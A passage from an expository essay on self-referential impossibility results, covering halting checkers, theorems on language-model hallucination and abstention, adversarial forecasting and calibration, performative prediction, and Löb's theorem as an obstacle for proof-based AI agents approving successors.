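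| How often the system answers "halts" | Chance that the program halts | Within 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of runs | At most 1% | No |
| Exactly half | At most 10%, as the procedure rarely reaches a decision | No |
| Less than half, but sometimes | At least 99% | No |
| Never | At least 99% | No claim to test |

A calibrated system that always finishes can therefore never answer "halts", but people who assume it is calibrated can prove that the program halts with probability at least 99%.

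Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must abstain on every run. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it tests only the answer "halts". A system could answer "does not halt" on a fifth of its runs and abstain on the others. The program fails to halt with probability at most 1%, which is within 0.25 of one fifth, so the system would still count as calibrated. The main conclusion still holds, because the system never gives the right answer.

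### A program that consults a person

The same construction applies to people. Suppose that a program displays its own text to Alice and asks whether it is well-behaved. It loops forever if she types "yes" within an hour and stops otherwise. If Alice never makes false claims, she will not type "yes", so the program stops. Her colleague Bob, who trusts her, can certify the program, and so can an AI system that assumes Alice is accurate. Alice can follow Bob's argument too, but typing "yes" within the hour would make its conclusion false. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definitions, an accurate and trusted Alice does not have human-level reasoning either.

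So the difference is between whoever the program consults and everyone else, and people have no general advantage over machines. Alice could type "don't know" on the screen while telling Bob by phone that the program will stop. An AI system with a second output that the program doesn't read could do the same. If the program also listened to the phone call, Alice could no longer do this.

Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose, who held that people can recognise truths that no machine can prove. They do not claim that people reason better in general. A central objection to the Lucas-Penrose argument is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this objection by explicitly assuming that the system is accurate, but Bob's certificate then depends on his being right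 to trust it. If the system is inaccurate and certifies Gödel_program, the program loops and Bob's verdict is wrong too.

They also acknowledge that a system with this limit may still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Training a successor to certify the original Gödel_program does not remove the limit, for the same reason that repairing `halts` does not. More speculatively, they suggest that programs that query a general-purpose system about themselves may not be far-fetched.

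### A world built to disagree with language models

Researchers call a language model's fluent but false statements "hallucinations". In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued that no language model can avoid them. In their formal setting, a world assigns exactly one right answer to every question. A model is any program that always returns an answer, and it can be trained on any finite number of questions with their right answers. A model hallucinates if it answers at least one question wrongly.

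Their proof is Cantor's, with models for rows and questions for columns. Each model gets a separate row for each stage of its training, and a numbering scheme puts all these rows into one list. In the small example below the answers are numbers, and the last two rows give the right answers in two different worlds:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **3** | 0 | 5 | 1 |
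| Model 2 | 1 | **2** | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 4 | **1** | 2 |
| Model 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | **4** |
| World A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| World B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

World A adds one to each bold entry, so each model is wrong on the question with its own number. This guarantees only one error per model. In World B, the correct answer to each question is instead the smallest number that does not appear in its column from the top down to and including the bold entry. Model 3, for example, is now wrong on question 3 and every later question. Every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onwards, so each model makes infinitely many errors and can be right only on the questions before its own number.

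The construction works even though the models train on the right answers. A model that has seen j examples is far enough down the list that its row affects only the answers to later questions, so the right answers can be worked out one question at a time.

No question in this proof refers to a model, but the proof relies on a contrived world in which the right answer to "What is the capital of France?" depends on what certain programs reply, as ordinary facts do not. To find the right answers, one runs the models and chooses something else, just as P does with its checker.

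Xu and colleagues prove that every model fails in some formal world, but if a program can compute a world's answers, some program gets them all right. It therefore does not follow that hallucination is inevitable in the real world, as they conclude on the grounds that their formal world is part of it. The theorem does establish that no training procedure can learn every computable rule from examples, which limits any universal problem solver. A system that consults a database or search engine gets information in another way, and Xu and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply to it.

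Some of their other examples do not need an opposing world. Suppose somebody asks a model to list every 50-letter string that uses only a and b. There are about a quadrillion, and a model whose running time grows moderately with the length of the question cannot write them all out. The question is ordinary and has a known answer, but the model fails for lack of time.

### What a system loses by abstaining

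Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never answer falsely. The limit comes from a pair of sets that no program can separate, such as the programs that return 1 and the programs that return 0. Suppose a system is asked whether a given program returns 1, and must always reply "yes", "no" or that it abstains. It cannot say "yes" for every program in the first set and "no" for every program in the second, even if it may abstain on programs that return nothing.

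A program can obtain its own text, ask the system whether the program with that text returns 1, and then return 0 if the reply is "yes" and 1 otherwise. If the system replies "yes", the program returns 0, so the reply is wrong. If it replies "no", the program returns 1, so the reply is also wrong. If it abstains, the program returns 1 and the system has failed to identify it. Hence no such system exists.

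Running the program gives the answer to every question the system had to answer. The difficulty is that the system must eventually reply, and it has no way to determine when to stop waiting for a program to finish. If it could wait forever, it would answer correctly on both sets by running each program and reporting the result.

Imamura's main example is the set of sentences that a formal theory of arithmetic can prove or refute. A system that always replies and never errs must abstain on some of these sentences, although a long enough search would settle each of them. This result does not hold for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where one program decides every sentence. Imamura says that this is a worst-case theorem and does not estimate how often deployed systems err.

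### Infinitely many errors and frequent errors

A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail rarely, but this distinction is easy to miss. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for instance, repeats the theorem about infinitely many errors and infers that each model fails on "not just rare edge cases".

Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, yet the chance that it gets the next question wrong is 1/2^20, about one in a million. A model that is wrong only on question 1 makes a single error, but users run into it half the time. If users instead spread their questions evenly over the first thousand, the first model is wrong 98% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. We cannot infer the error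 rate from the number of wrong answers without knowing which questions people ask.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove both kinds of result in one setting. Their negative theorem is stronger than that of Xu and colleagues because it gives a single world in which every possible model errs infinitely often. However, no program can compute the right answers in that world.

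Their positive theorem holds in every world, including that one. It guarantees that, given enough examples, a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. The method memorises each training question with its answer, returns the stored answer when the question comes up again, and returns an empty reply to anything else. This works because, whatever the distribution of questions, some finite set of them accounts for, say, 99.9% of what users ask, and a large enough sample will contain nearly all of that set, weighted by how often each question is asked.

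The theorem holds if the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask, and if every recorded answer is acceptable. It assumes nothing about grammar or meaning. The number of examples needed depends on the distribution, and a developer can calculate it in advance only if they know how rarely long questions occur. In the worst case it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion strings of ten characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this growth, but they do not take it as a forecast for real models, which can exploit regularities in language.

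Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the data or the algorithm must be to blame when hallucinations cause trouble in practice. This is a convincing reply to the diagonal argument, because the diagonal theorem also holds where errors are negligible and so can't explain why a given model errs often. The conclusion is less reassuring for a developer, because a dataset that exists in theory may be impossible to collect. Suzuki and colleagues also point out that data compression routinely ignores sequences that are numerous but improbable, though they accept that this may be less acceptable in other applications.

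### When an opponent chooses the questions

The result depends on whether the distribution or the amount of data is chosen first. In the positive theorem, the distribution is fixed first, and the developer then collects enough data. Suzuki and colleagues also prove a result for an opponent who chooses the distribution and the right answers after learning how much data the developer will have. If the developer will have a million examples, the opponent can spread the probability evenly over at least two million questions with arbitrary answers. Training covers at most half of them, and the opponent can pick right answers that the model's guesses on the others will miss. The model's expected error rate is then at least one half.

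An opponent who arrives after training needs even less, because the questions no longer have to come from the training distribution. Anyone who finds a single wrong answer can keep repeating the question that produced it, so an error that occurs once in a million ordinary questions occurs every time. One wrong answer is enough for this, even if the model has infinitely many. A low error rate among ordinary users is therefore weak evidence about how a system will perform under attack.

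Abstention helps against some attacks. If an opponent submits Gödel_program to an accurate system, the system replies "don't know", so it fails to answer the question but doesn't assert anything false.

### Inevitable errors in an open world

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues without a diagonal construction that hallucination is inevitable. He objects that Ziwei Xu and colleagues need infinitely many inputs, but real inputs have a maximum length, so a model could in theory memorise them all. He also objects that they allow only one right answer per question and count "I don't know" as an error.

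Bowen Xu's own argument starts from induction. A system learns from a finite past, and the future need not resemble it. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day, concludes that this will continue, and is then slaughtered. Xu accepts that more data can make errors rare if the questions in use match those in training, as Suzuki and colleagues assume. He denies that a system meant to handle any task, anywhere and at any time, can count on such a match.

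He separates two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts something in its training data, and further training can correct this. In false generalisation, the data support several rules and the model adopts one that is wrong for a new case. Abstaining on every new case would prevent false generalisation, but a system that has learned "x*2=x+x" should not answer "I don't know" when asked for 1*2. A second model trained to detect false answers does not solve the problem, because it too has to generalise to new cases.

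This argument applies to ordinary cases, since facts can change or turn out differently without anybody consulting the model. But it does not show that errors are "inevitable", because a system with no guarantee of generalising correctly could still be right about every new case it encounters. The argument also gives no error rate.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, gives another argument that does not use a diagonal construction. He treats a model's internal components as bidders that compete to shape the answer. When all of them compete over a fact that they share, no way of combining them can at once report their knowledge truthfully, add no unjustified confidence, keep every relevant component involved and give the best available answer. Karpowicz counts the excess confidence as hallucination even if the answer is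 true. He says his result does not prove that every model or every query must fail.

Karpowicz cites a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala on how often models hallucinate. By his summary, a calibrated model must hallucinate at least as often as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. These are ordinary facts that few people wrote about, and the bound would hold even if no program ever consulted the model. Imamura mentions that training and evaluation may also encourage hallucination by rewarding confident guesses over admissions of ignorance.

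## Proofs that every forecaster can be made to fail

Defeating a forecaster takes a simpler construction than defeating a halting checker, because the outcome comes after the forecast and can depend on it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this dependence in 1963 to argue against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme for finding formal rules that determine how strongly evidence supports a prediction.

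### Putnam's sequence

Some forecasting methods read a sequence of 0s and 1s one term at a time and give a probability for the next term. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026), Putnam thought such a method should eventually learn every pattern that a program can produce, and should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions.

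For any computable forecasting method, there is a program that runs the method on the terms so far and then prints a term to which the method gives a probability of at most 0.5. Since a program produces this sequence, the method ought to learn it. But after ten terms, the method has given the sequence a probability of at most 1/1,024, and this bound halves with every further term. Anyone who has the program can still predict the sequence perfectly.

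The opposing sequence for a simple method can also be simple. Laplace's rule estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of terms so far plus two. The first estimate is 1/2, and if we print 0 whenever 0 and 1 are equally likely, the first term is 0. The estimate then falls to 1/3, so the next term is 1, which brings the estimate back to 1/2. The sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A method that can learn alternation has a different opposing sequence, which is usually less simple.

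The program that prints the sequence gives the method the terms printed so far, so the method forecasts the program's next term. The program does not need its own text to do this. This satisfies the weaker form of the self-reference condition.

### Mixing all the methods together

One reply to Putnam is to combine all computable forecasting methods into one. The combined method gives each method on a list a positive starting weight and averages their forecasts by weight. After each term, it multiplies each method's weight by the probability that the method gave to that term. Methods that forecast well soon dominate the average.

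We can measure a forecaster's loss on each term in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to the term that occurred. The loss is 0 bits if p is 1, and 1 bit if p is one half. Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any method on the list by at most a constant, which depends only on that method's starting weight. If the weight is 1/1,000, the constant is about 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

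A mixture of all computable forecasting methods would be universal, meaning that its total loss would exceed any one method's by at most a constant, but no program can compute it. If one could, Putnam's program would run it and print a sequence on which the mixture loses at least one bit per term. A method that runs Putnam's program would lose nothing on that sequence, so the difference between their losses would eventually exceed any constant. The mixture can't be computed because no program can list exactly the methods that always return a forecast.

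Ray Solomonoff, in 1964, and Leonid Levin, a few years later, extended the list to include methods whose calculations may never finish. A program can produce this longer list, just as a program can simulate every other program if it runs forever. However, the mixture's forecasts are then computable only in the limit. A program can produce better and better approximations to a forecast, but no program can compute in general how close the current approximation is.

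Some people therefore propose using a computable approximation in practice. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that, by Putnam's argument, every such approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. The guarantee that made the ideal method attractive does not hold for any method a computer can run. The approximation may still do well on the sequences people encounter, because Putnam's argument is about the worst case.

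### How complex a good predictor must be

A developer might settle for a predictor that learns every *simple* sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Its predictors output 0 or 1, and a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

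The program for a predictor's opposing sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra lines that flip each prediction, so the opposing sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. If it were much simpler, its opposing sequence would have a complexity below n, and the predictor would have to learn a sequence on which it is always wrong.

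Legg's bound is about learning *all* sequences up to a given complexity, so a predictor can still learn some sequences more complex than itself. For example, one that always predicts 0 is eventually right about any sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with 0s forever.

The bound is nearly exact, because a predictor of slightly more than n bits is enough. It stores the number h of programs with at most n bits that print forever. To predict the next term, it runs all programs with at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed that term, and then uses the term from one that matches the sequence so far. Eventually, only the h programs that print forever produce enough terms, and the wrong ones among them have already differed from the sequence.

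No program can construct this predictor for every n, because no program can calculate h from n. If one could, a short program would describe the predictor for n = 1,000,000, contradicting the lower bound. Legg concludes that powerful general predictors exist but cannot be simple. He allows unlimited time and data, and notes that similar results hold when computation time is taken into account, since flipping a prediction takes almost no computation.

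Legg also considers predictors that choose at random. A program can estimate how likely the predictor is to say 1 and then print the term the predictor is less likely to predict, so the predictor is right no more than about half the time. Randomness helps a forecaster more when the goal is different.

### Calibration and the opposing rainmaker

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is not wrong if the day is dry. We can only judge such forecasts over many days, by whether they are calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for other probabilities.

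Theorists often call whatever produces the weather "Nature" and imagine it as an opponent. Suppose that Nature sees each day's forecast and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The forecaster in this example uses Laplace's rule, rounded down to the nearest tenth:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
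| Weather | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain |

The average forecast, 0.44, is close to the fraction of days on which it rained, 0.5. But it never rained on the five days with a forecast of 0.5, and it always rained on the five days with a lower forecast.

No deterministic rule can avoid this failure. Whenever the forecast is below 0.5, it rains, so the frequency of rain at that forecast is 1. Whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more, it stays dry, so the frequency is 0. Every forecast the rule uses is therefore wrong by at least 0.5.

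David Oakes and A. P. Dawid published this kind of argument in 1985. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) was a reply to an earlier paper by Dawid about Bayesian forecasters, who start from a set of probabilities and update them on evidence. The forecaster need not be computable, because Nature only needs access to the forecast.

### How a random forecast escapes

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomize can be calibrated whatever the weather does. The forecaster assigns a probability to each possible forecast and then draws one at random. Nature may know the forecaster's method, these probabilities and all past events, but must choose the day's weather without knowing that day's draw.

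In the ten-day example, each forecast's error is the difference between the number of rainy days and the number the forecast implied. The four days with a forecast of 0.4 implied 1.6 rainy days, and it rained on all 4, an excess of 2.4. The five days with a forecast of 0.5 implied 2.5 rainy days, and it rained on none, a shortfall of 2.5. For day 11, the forecaster draws 0.4 with probability 51% and 0.5 with probability 49%, so the forecast with the smaller error is slightly more likely.

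If it rains, either the excess at 0.4 grows to 3.0 or the shortfall at 0.5 shrinks to 2.0, depending on the forecast. If it stays dry, either the excess shrinks to 2.0 or the shortfall grows to 3.0. Neither outcome is certain to increase the error. Whether or not it rains, the sum of the squared errors rises by only about 0.5 on average, whereas a fixed forecast of 0.5 followed by a dry day would raise it by 2.75.

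The forecaster can always find two neighbouring forecasts where an excess of rain gives way to a shortfall, because a forecast of 0 can never have a shortfall and a forecast of 1 can never have an excess. Over many days, the errors stay small relative to the number of days, and a finer scale of permitted forecasts makes them as small as one likes.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, proves that calibrated forecasts exist without giving a method for making them. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy, including any randomness in it, could announce the true probability of rain every day. The minimax theorem from game theory states that, in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player is at no disadvantage in choosing a randomized strategy first. So one randomized strategy must work against every strategy of Nature. Hart shows that N³ days suffice for an error of at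 most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.1.

Randomness removes one of the five conditions, the opponent's access to the verdict. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except the randomization. If Nature could see the random draw before choosing the weather, it could again make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, and randomizing would not help the forecaster.

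### What calibration does not guarantee

Randomizing makes calibration achievable again, but it does not restore the ability to predict, which Putnam and Legg asked for. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0% and is always right. The other forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first predicts which days will be rainy.

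*Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) describes the possibility of guaranteed calibration as a negative result in one respect, because a meteorologist who knows nothing can imitate an expert. Identifying experts therefore requires a test other than calibration.

The guarantee also depends on how the inspector sorts the days. Suppose Nature makes it rain whenever the average of the forecaster's odds is below 0.5, which it can do without seeing the draw. An inspector who groups the days by the forecast drawn may find nothing wrong. But an inspector who knows the odds can pick out the days when the average was below 0.5, and will find that it rained on all of them. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) also extends Oakes's example to forecasters who randomize.

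### Public forecasts with a fixed point

Unlike the weather, people can react to forecasts about them. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because the public may react to a forecast in a way that makes it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied with a fixed-point argument.

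Simon studied elections. Voters may move towards the candidate who is ahead in the forecast (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose that a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a published forecast, and that every point above 50 in a published forecast reduces the candidate's share by 0.3 points. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 57%, so the forecast is wrong. A published forecast of 57.7% would be correct, because the candidate would then get 57.7%.

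Such a forecast exists whenever the result depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the result by as little as one likes. Let f(p) be the vote share that follows when the pollster publishes p. At p = 0%, f(p) cannot be below p, and at p = 100% it cannot be above p. Since f is continuous, f(p) must equal p for some p from 0% to 100%. For several candidates, the existence of such a forecast follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

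The opposing rainmaker avoids this conclusion because its response jumps. The chance of rain is 1 just below a forecast of 0.5 and 0 at 0.5, so it skips 0.5, where it would match the forecast. Of the five conditions, a continuous reaction fails the one that requires an opposing response without a fixed point. Votes come in whole numbers, so the response of real voters always has small jumps. But if adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast is wrong by at most one vote.

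The argument assumes that someone could predict the result in private and knows how people will react. It proves that a correct public forecast exists, but it does not show how a pollster could find one by trial and error.

### When retraining settles

Organisations often deal with such reactions by retraining their predictive models on new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study when this works. They call a prediction performative if it influences the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. They call a model stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

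In one example, the outcome is 1 if the model's forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining does settle. The sensitivity ε is the largest shift in the data that a one-unit change in the model can cause. The loss function, which measures how bad the model's errors are, must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, and its slope must change at a rate of at most β when the model or the data change. If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1, so the model converges to a single stable point.

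When a model predicts one number and the loss is the squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The outcome must move by less than the forecast does. In the election example, the pollster can "retrain" by publishing the last result as the next forecast, if the same reaction occurs each time. The table shows an underdog effect of 0.3 points per point of forecast, and a stronger one of 1.2:

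| | Effect of 0.3 | Effect of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 60 | 60 |
| After 1 round | 57 | 48 |
| After 2 rounds | 57.9 | 62.4 |
| After 3 rounds | 57.6 | 45.1 |
| After 4 rounds | 57.7 | 65.9 |
| Accurate forecast | 57.7 | 54.5 |

An accurate forecast exists in both columns, as the argument from 1954 guarantees, but in the column with the stronger effect, retraining moves away from it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if any one of their conditions is dropped, retraining never settles in some cases.

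*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that also using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. In the right-hand column, a pollster who averages the last two results would publish 60, 48, 55.2, 58.1, 52.0, 53.9 and so on, with gradually shrinking swings around 54.5.

A stable model is not always the most accurate one. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the forecast partly causes the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an event for some group of people is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, because the event then happens 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the event then happens only 77% of the time, because the exaggerated forecast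 makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict.

### Accurate forecasts of any reaction

Real reactions to a forecast can be discontinuous. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can change what happens to a student.

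Perdomo proves that a forecaster can cope even with this. The forecaster starts with an algorithm that stays calibrated against an opponent, runs it for n rounds on real cases, and records the prediction rule used in each round. For each new case, it picks one of the recorded rules at random. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The forecaster does not need to know how people react, and they need not react continuously. The proof does assume that outcomes are bounded and that a forecast affects only the outcome, not the information the forecast was based on.

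This is consistent with the example of the opposing rainmaker, even though people here also react to the forecast actually drawn, because the standard of accuracy is different. The algorithms that Perdomo uses guarantee accuracy against tests that vary continuously with the forecast, so no test can treat 0.499 and 0.501 as entirely different forecasts. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, and the forecaster announces 0.499 and 0.501 equally often. An inspector who checks the two forecasts separately finds that rain always follows 0.499 and never follows 0.501, while one who pools them finds an average forecast of 0.5 and rain half the time. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, treats statements about its own probabilities in a similar way.

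Perdomo's result shows that a forecaster can be right on average among nearly identical forecasts, so it does not refute Oakes. That kind of accuracy is enough for many purposes, but it is useless to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

### Accuracy and good outcomes

Perdomo himself shows that such forecasts can be very poor. In his example, the chance of an event is 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 lower otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is calibrated. But the event is then close to a coin flip, and the average squared error is about 0.25, which is about the highest possible in this setting. A forecaster who always announced 0 would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would happen 1% of the time.

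A forecast of 1 would be as accurate as a forecast of 0, because the event would then happen 99% of the time and the error would again be 0.01. If the event is an illness, it matters a great deal which one the forecaster picks, but accuracy is no basis for choosing between them.

Accuracy can also conflict with a good outcome. Suppose a school gives more help to students with a higher predicted risk of dropping out, and the actual risk is 80% minus 0.6 times the prediction. The accurate prediction is 50%, which leads to half the students dropping out. If the school predicted 100%, only 20% would drop out, but the prediction would be badly wrong. Perdomo notes that success can be measured by outcomes instead of accuracy. Someone then has to decide which outcomes are good, and what to do about forecasts that work only because people believe something false.

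### Evidence from elections

These results describe possible reactions to forecasts. Actual reactions are difficult to measure, because to show that a published forecast defeated itself, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. Perdomo and colleagues test retraining on a real data set about loan applicants, but they calculate the applicants' reactions from a formula, so the test provides little evidence of how strongly people respond.

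Experiments can compare voters who receive different information. *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections* (Fleitas, 1971) studied changes in voting that seemed to result from campaign strategies. Fleitas chose elections where voters have little public information about issues or parties, as in many local contests. Such voters may be unusually easy to influence, so his results may not carry over to national elections. He measured changes in votes, not whether a published forecast came true.

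British general elections once took place over several days, so some people voted after the first results were known. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885–1910* studies elections from this period and notes in its introduction that researchers still disagree about whether early leaders usually extend their lead or lose some of it. Early results are votes rather than forecasts, and because districts that vote later may differ from those that vote first, a change in the lead is not necessarily a reaction to the news.

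Even a clear underdog effect would be much weaker than the opposing response in the proofs. If publishing a forecast of 60% lowers the result to 57%, the forecast is wrong by three points, and a pollster who has measured the effect can allow for it. To make every forecast fail, voters would have to reverse the result at some exact threshold, even when the forecast was very close to it.

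## Proofs that an agent cannot fully trust its own reasoning

A designer who won't accept a forecaster's risk of error could build an agent that acts only when it has a formal proof that the action is safe. This agent can check any proof it has found, but it can't prove in advance that its later proofs will have true conclusions. It therefore can't approve a successor that works exactly as it does. Both limits follow from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

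### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for arithmetic. Numbers can encode proofs in T, so T can express statements about which proofs exist. The notation □A stands for the sentence "T proves A".

If everything that T proves is true, then the sentence □A → A ("if T proves A, then A") is true for every A. Together these sentences state that T is sound. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only if T proves A. For example, unless T proves Goldbach's conjecture, T cannot prove that the conjecture is true if T proves it.

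The proof relies on three facts about T:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can retrace the proof.
- (b) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because anyone can join a proof of A → B to a proof of A.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A, because T can carry out the argument for (a) itself.

Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of these lines:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
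| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → A) | Choice of ψ |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → A)) | Line 1 and (a) |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → A) | Line 2 and (b) |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □A) | Line 3 and (b) |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | (c) |
| 6 | □ψ → □A | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □A → A | Assumption |
| 8 | □ψ → A | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | Lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □ψ | Line 9 and (a) |
| 11 | A | Lines 8 and 10 |

Only line 1 needs a self-referential sentence, and the other lines are ordinary logic. The sentence ψ amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then A", and it exists for the same reason that a program can obtain its own text.

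If A is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then ψ amounts to "T does not prove this sentence", which is the sentence Gödel used. The theorem then implies that T proves its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The sentence ψ refers to itself, like the program P from the halting proof, but it isn't constructed to contradict anything. Under the assumption in line 7, T proves ψ, and A follows.

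### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. They wanted agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which they called "tiling" after the way one tile repeats across a floor. They called the difficulty that the theorem creates for such agents the Löbian obstacle.

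Suppose that an agent controls the gates of a dam. It opens a gate only if it has a proof in T that doing so will not flood the town below. An engineer offers to replace it with a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same system T. Replacing itself is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that the replacement will not flood the town. It can try to reason as follows:

1. The successor will open a gate only if it finds a proof in T that this is safe.
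2. So if the successor opens a gate, T proves that this is safe.
3. So if the successor opens a gate, this is safe.

T can prove the first two steps from the successor's code. The third step needs □S → S, where S is the statement that opening the gate is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it proves S. Before switching on the successor, the agent would have to prove that everything the successor might do is safe, and the successor's speed would then be of little use.

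The agent can't get around this by proving the third step for all actions at once. If T proved that its safety proofs are always right, T would prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates during a storm. If T can also prove that opening them would flood the town, T is inconsistent.

According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the same problem arises when a single agent reasons about its own future behaviour. If waiting until tomorrow counts as an action, the agent at the dam needs a proof that waiting is safe. It can't prove this, because tomorrow it will act on proofs it hasn't found yet, so its own rule forbids it to wait.

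LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust between such agents as a formal proof that whatever the later agent concludes will be true. If the later agent sends over its proof before opening a gate, the earlier agent can check it line by line and accept the conclusion. The obstacle arises because trust must also cover proofs that nobody has found yet.

### The contrived sentence and the ordinary successor

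The halting proof shows that the checker fails on P, a program written to defeat it. Löb's theorem applies to every sentence A, and the contrived sentence ψ occurs only in its proof. If T does not prove A, then T does not prove □A → A either, whether A is about gates, prime numbers or anything else.

The agent at the dam therefore fails on the most ordinary successor it could have, a copy of itself. The successor doesn't consult the agent and wasn't designed to contradict it or to be difficult, so keeping pathological programs away from the agent would not help.

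Allowing the agent to answer "don't know" doesn't help either, although it lets a halting checker avoid every error. The proof-based agent already abstains whenever it lacks a proof, and the obstacle is that it must abstain about its own copy.

However, the obstacle arises only for an agent that requires a formal proof of safety and whose successors' safety depends on the truth of what they prove. An agent can approve a successor for other reasons. For example, if the new program can open only one small gate, and that gate can't release enough water to flood the town, T can prove that the successor is safe without knowing anything about its reasoning.

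### A descending chain of systems

The obvious repair is to add the missing axioms. Let T1 be T together with the axiom □A → A for every sentence A, where □ still means "T proves". An agent that uses T1 can complete the third step for a successor that uses T. But Löb's theorem applies to T1 as well, so this agent can't approve a successor that uses T1. Adding the soundness of T1 gives T2, and so on:

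| Generation | System the agent uses | Strongest of these systems it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T3 | T2 |
| 2 | T2 | T1 |
| 3 | T1 | T |
| 4 | T | None |

The fourth agent can still approve successors that use a theory weaker than T, but if this continues, the successors eventually become too weak to prove useful things. Starting at level one billion allows a billion generations. Logicians can continue the hierarchy past all the finite levels, but every path downwards still ends after finitely many steps. People also build successors to be better than their predecessors, and here each one can prove less.

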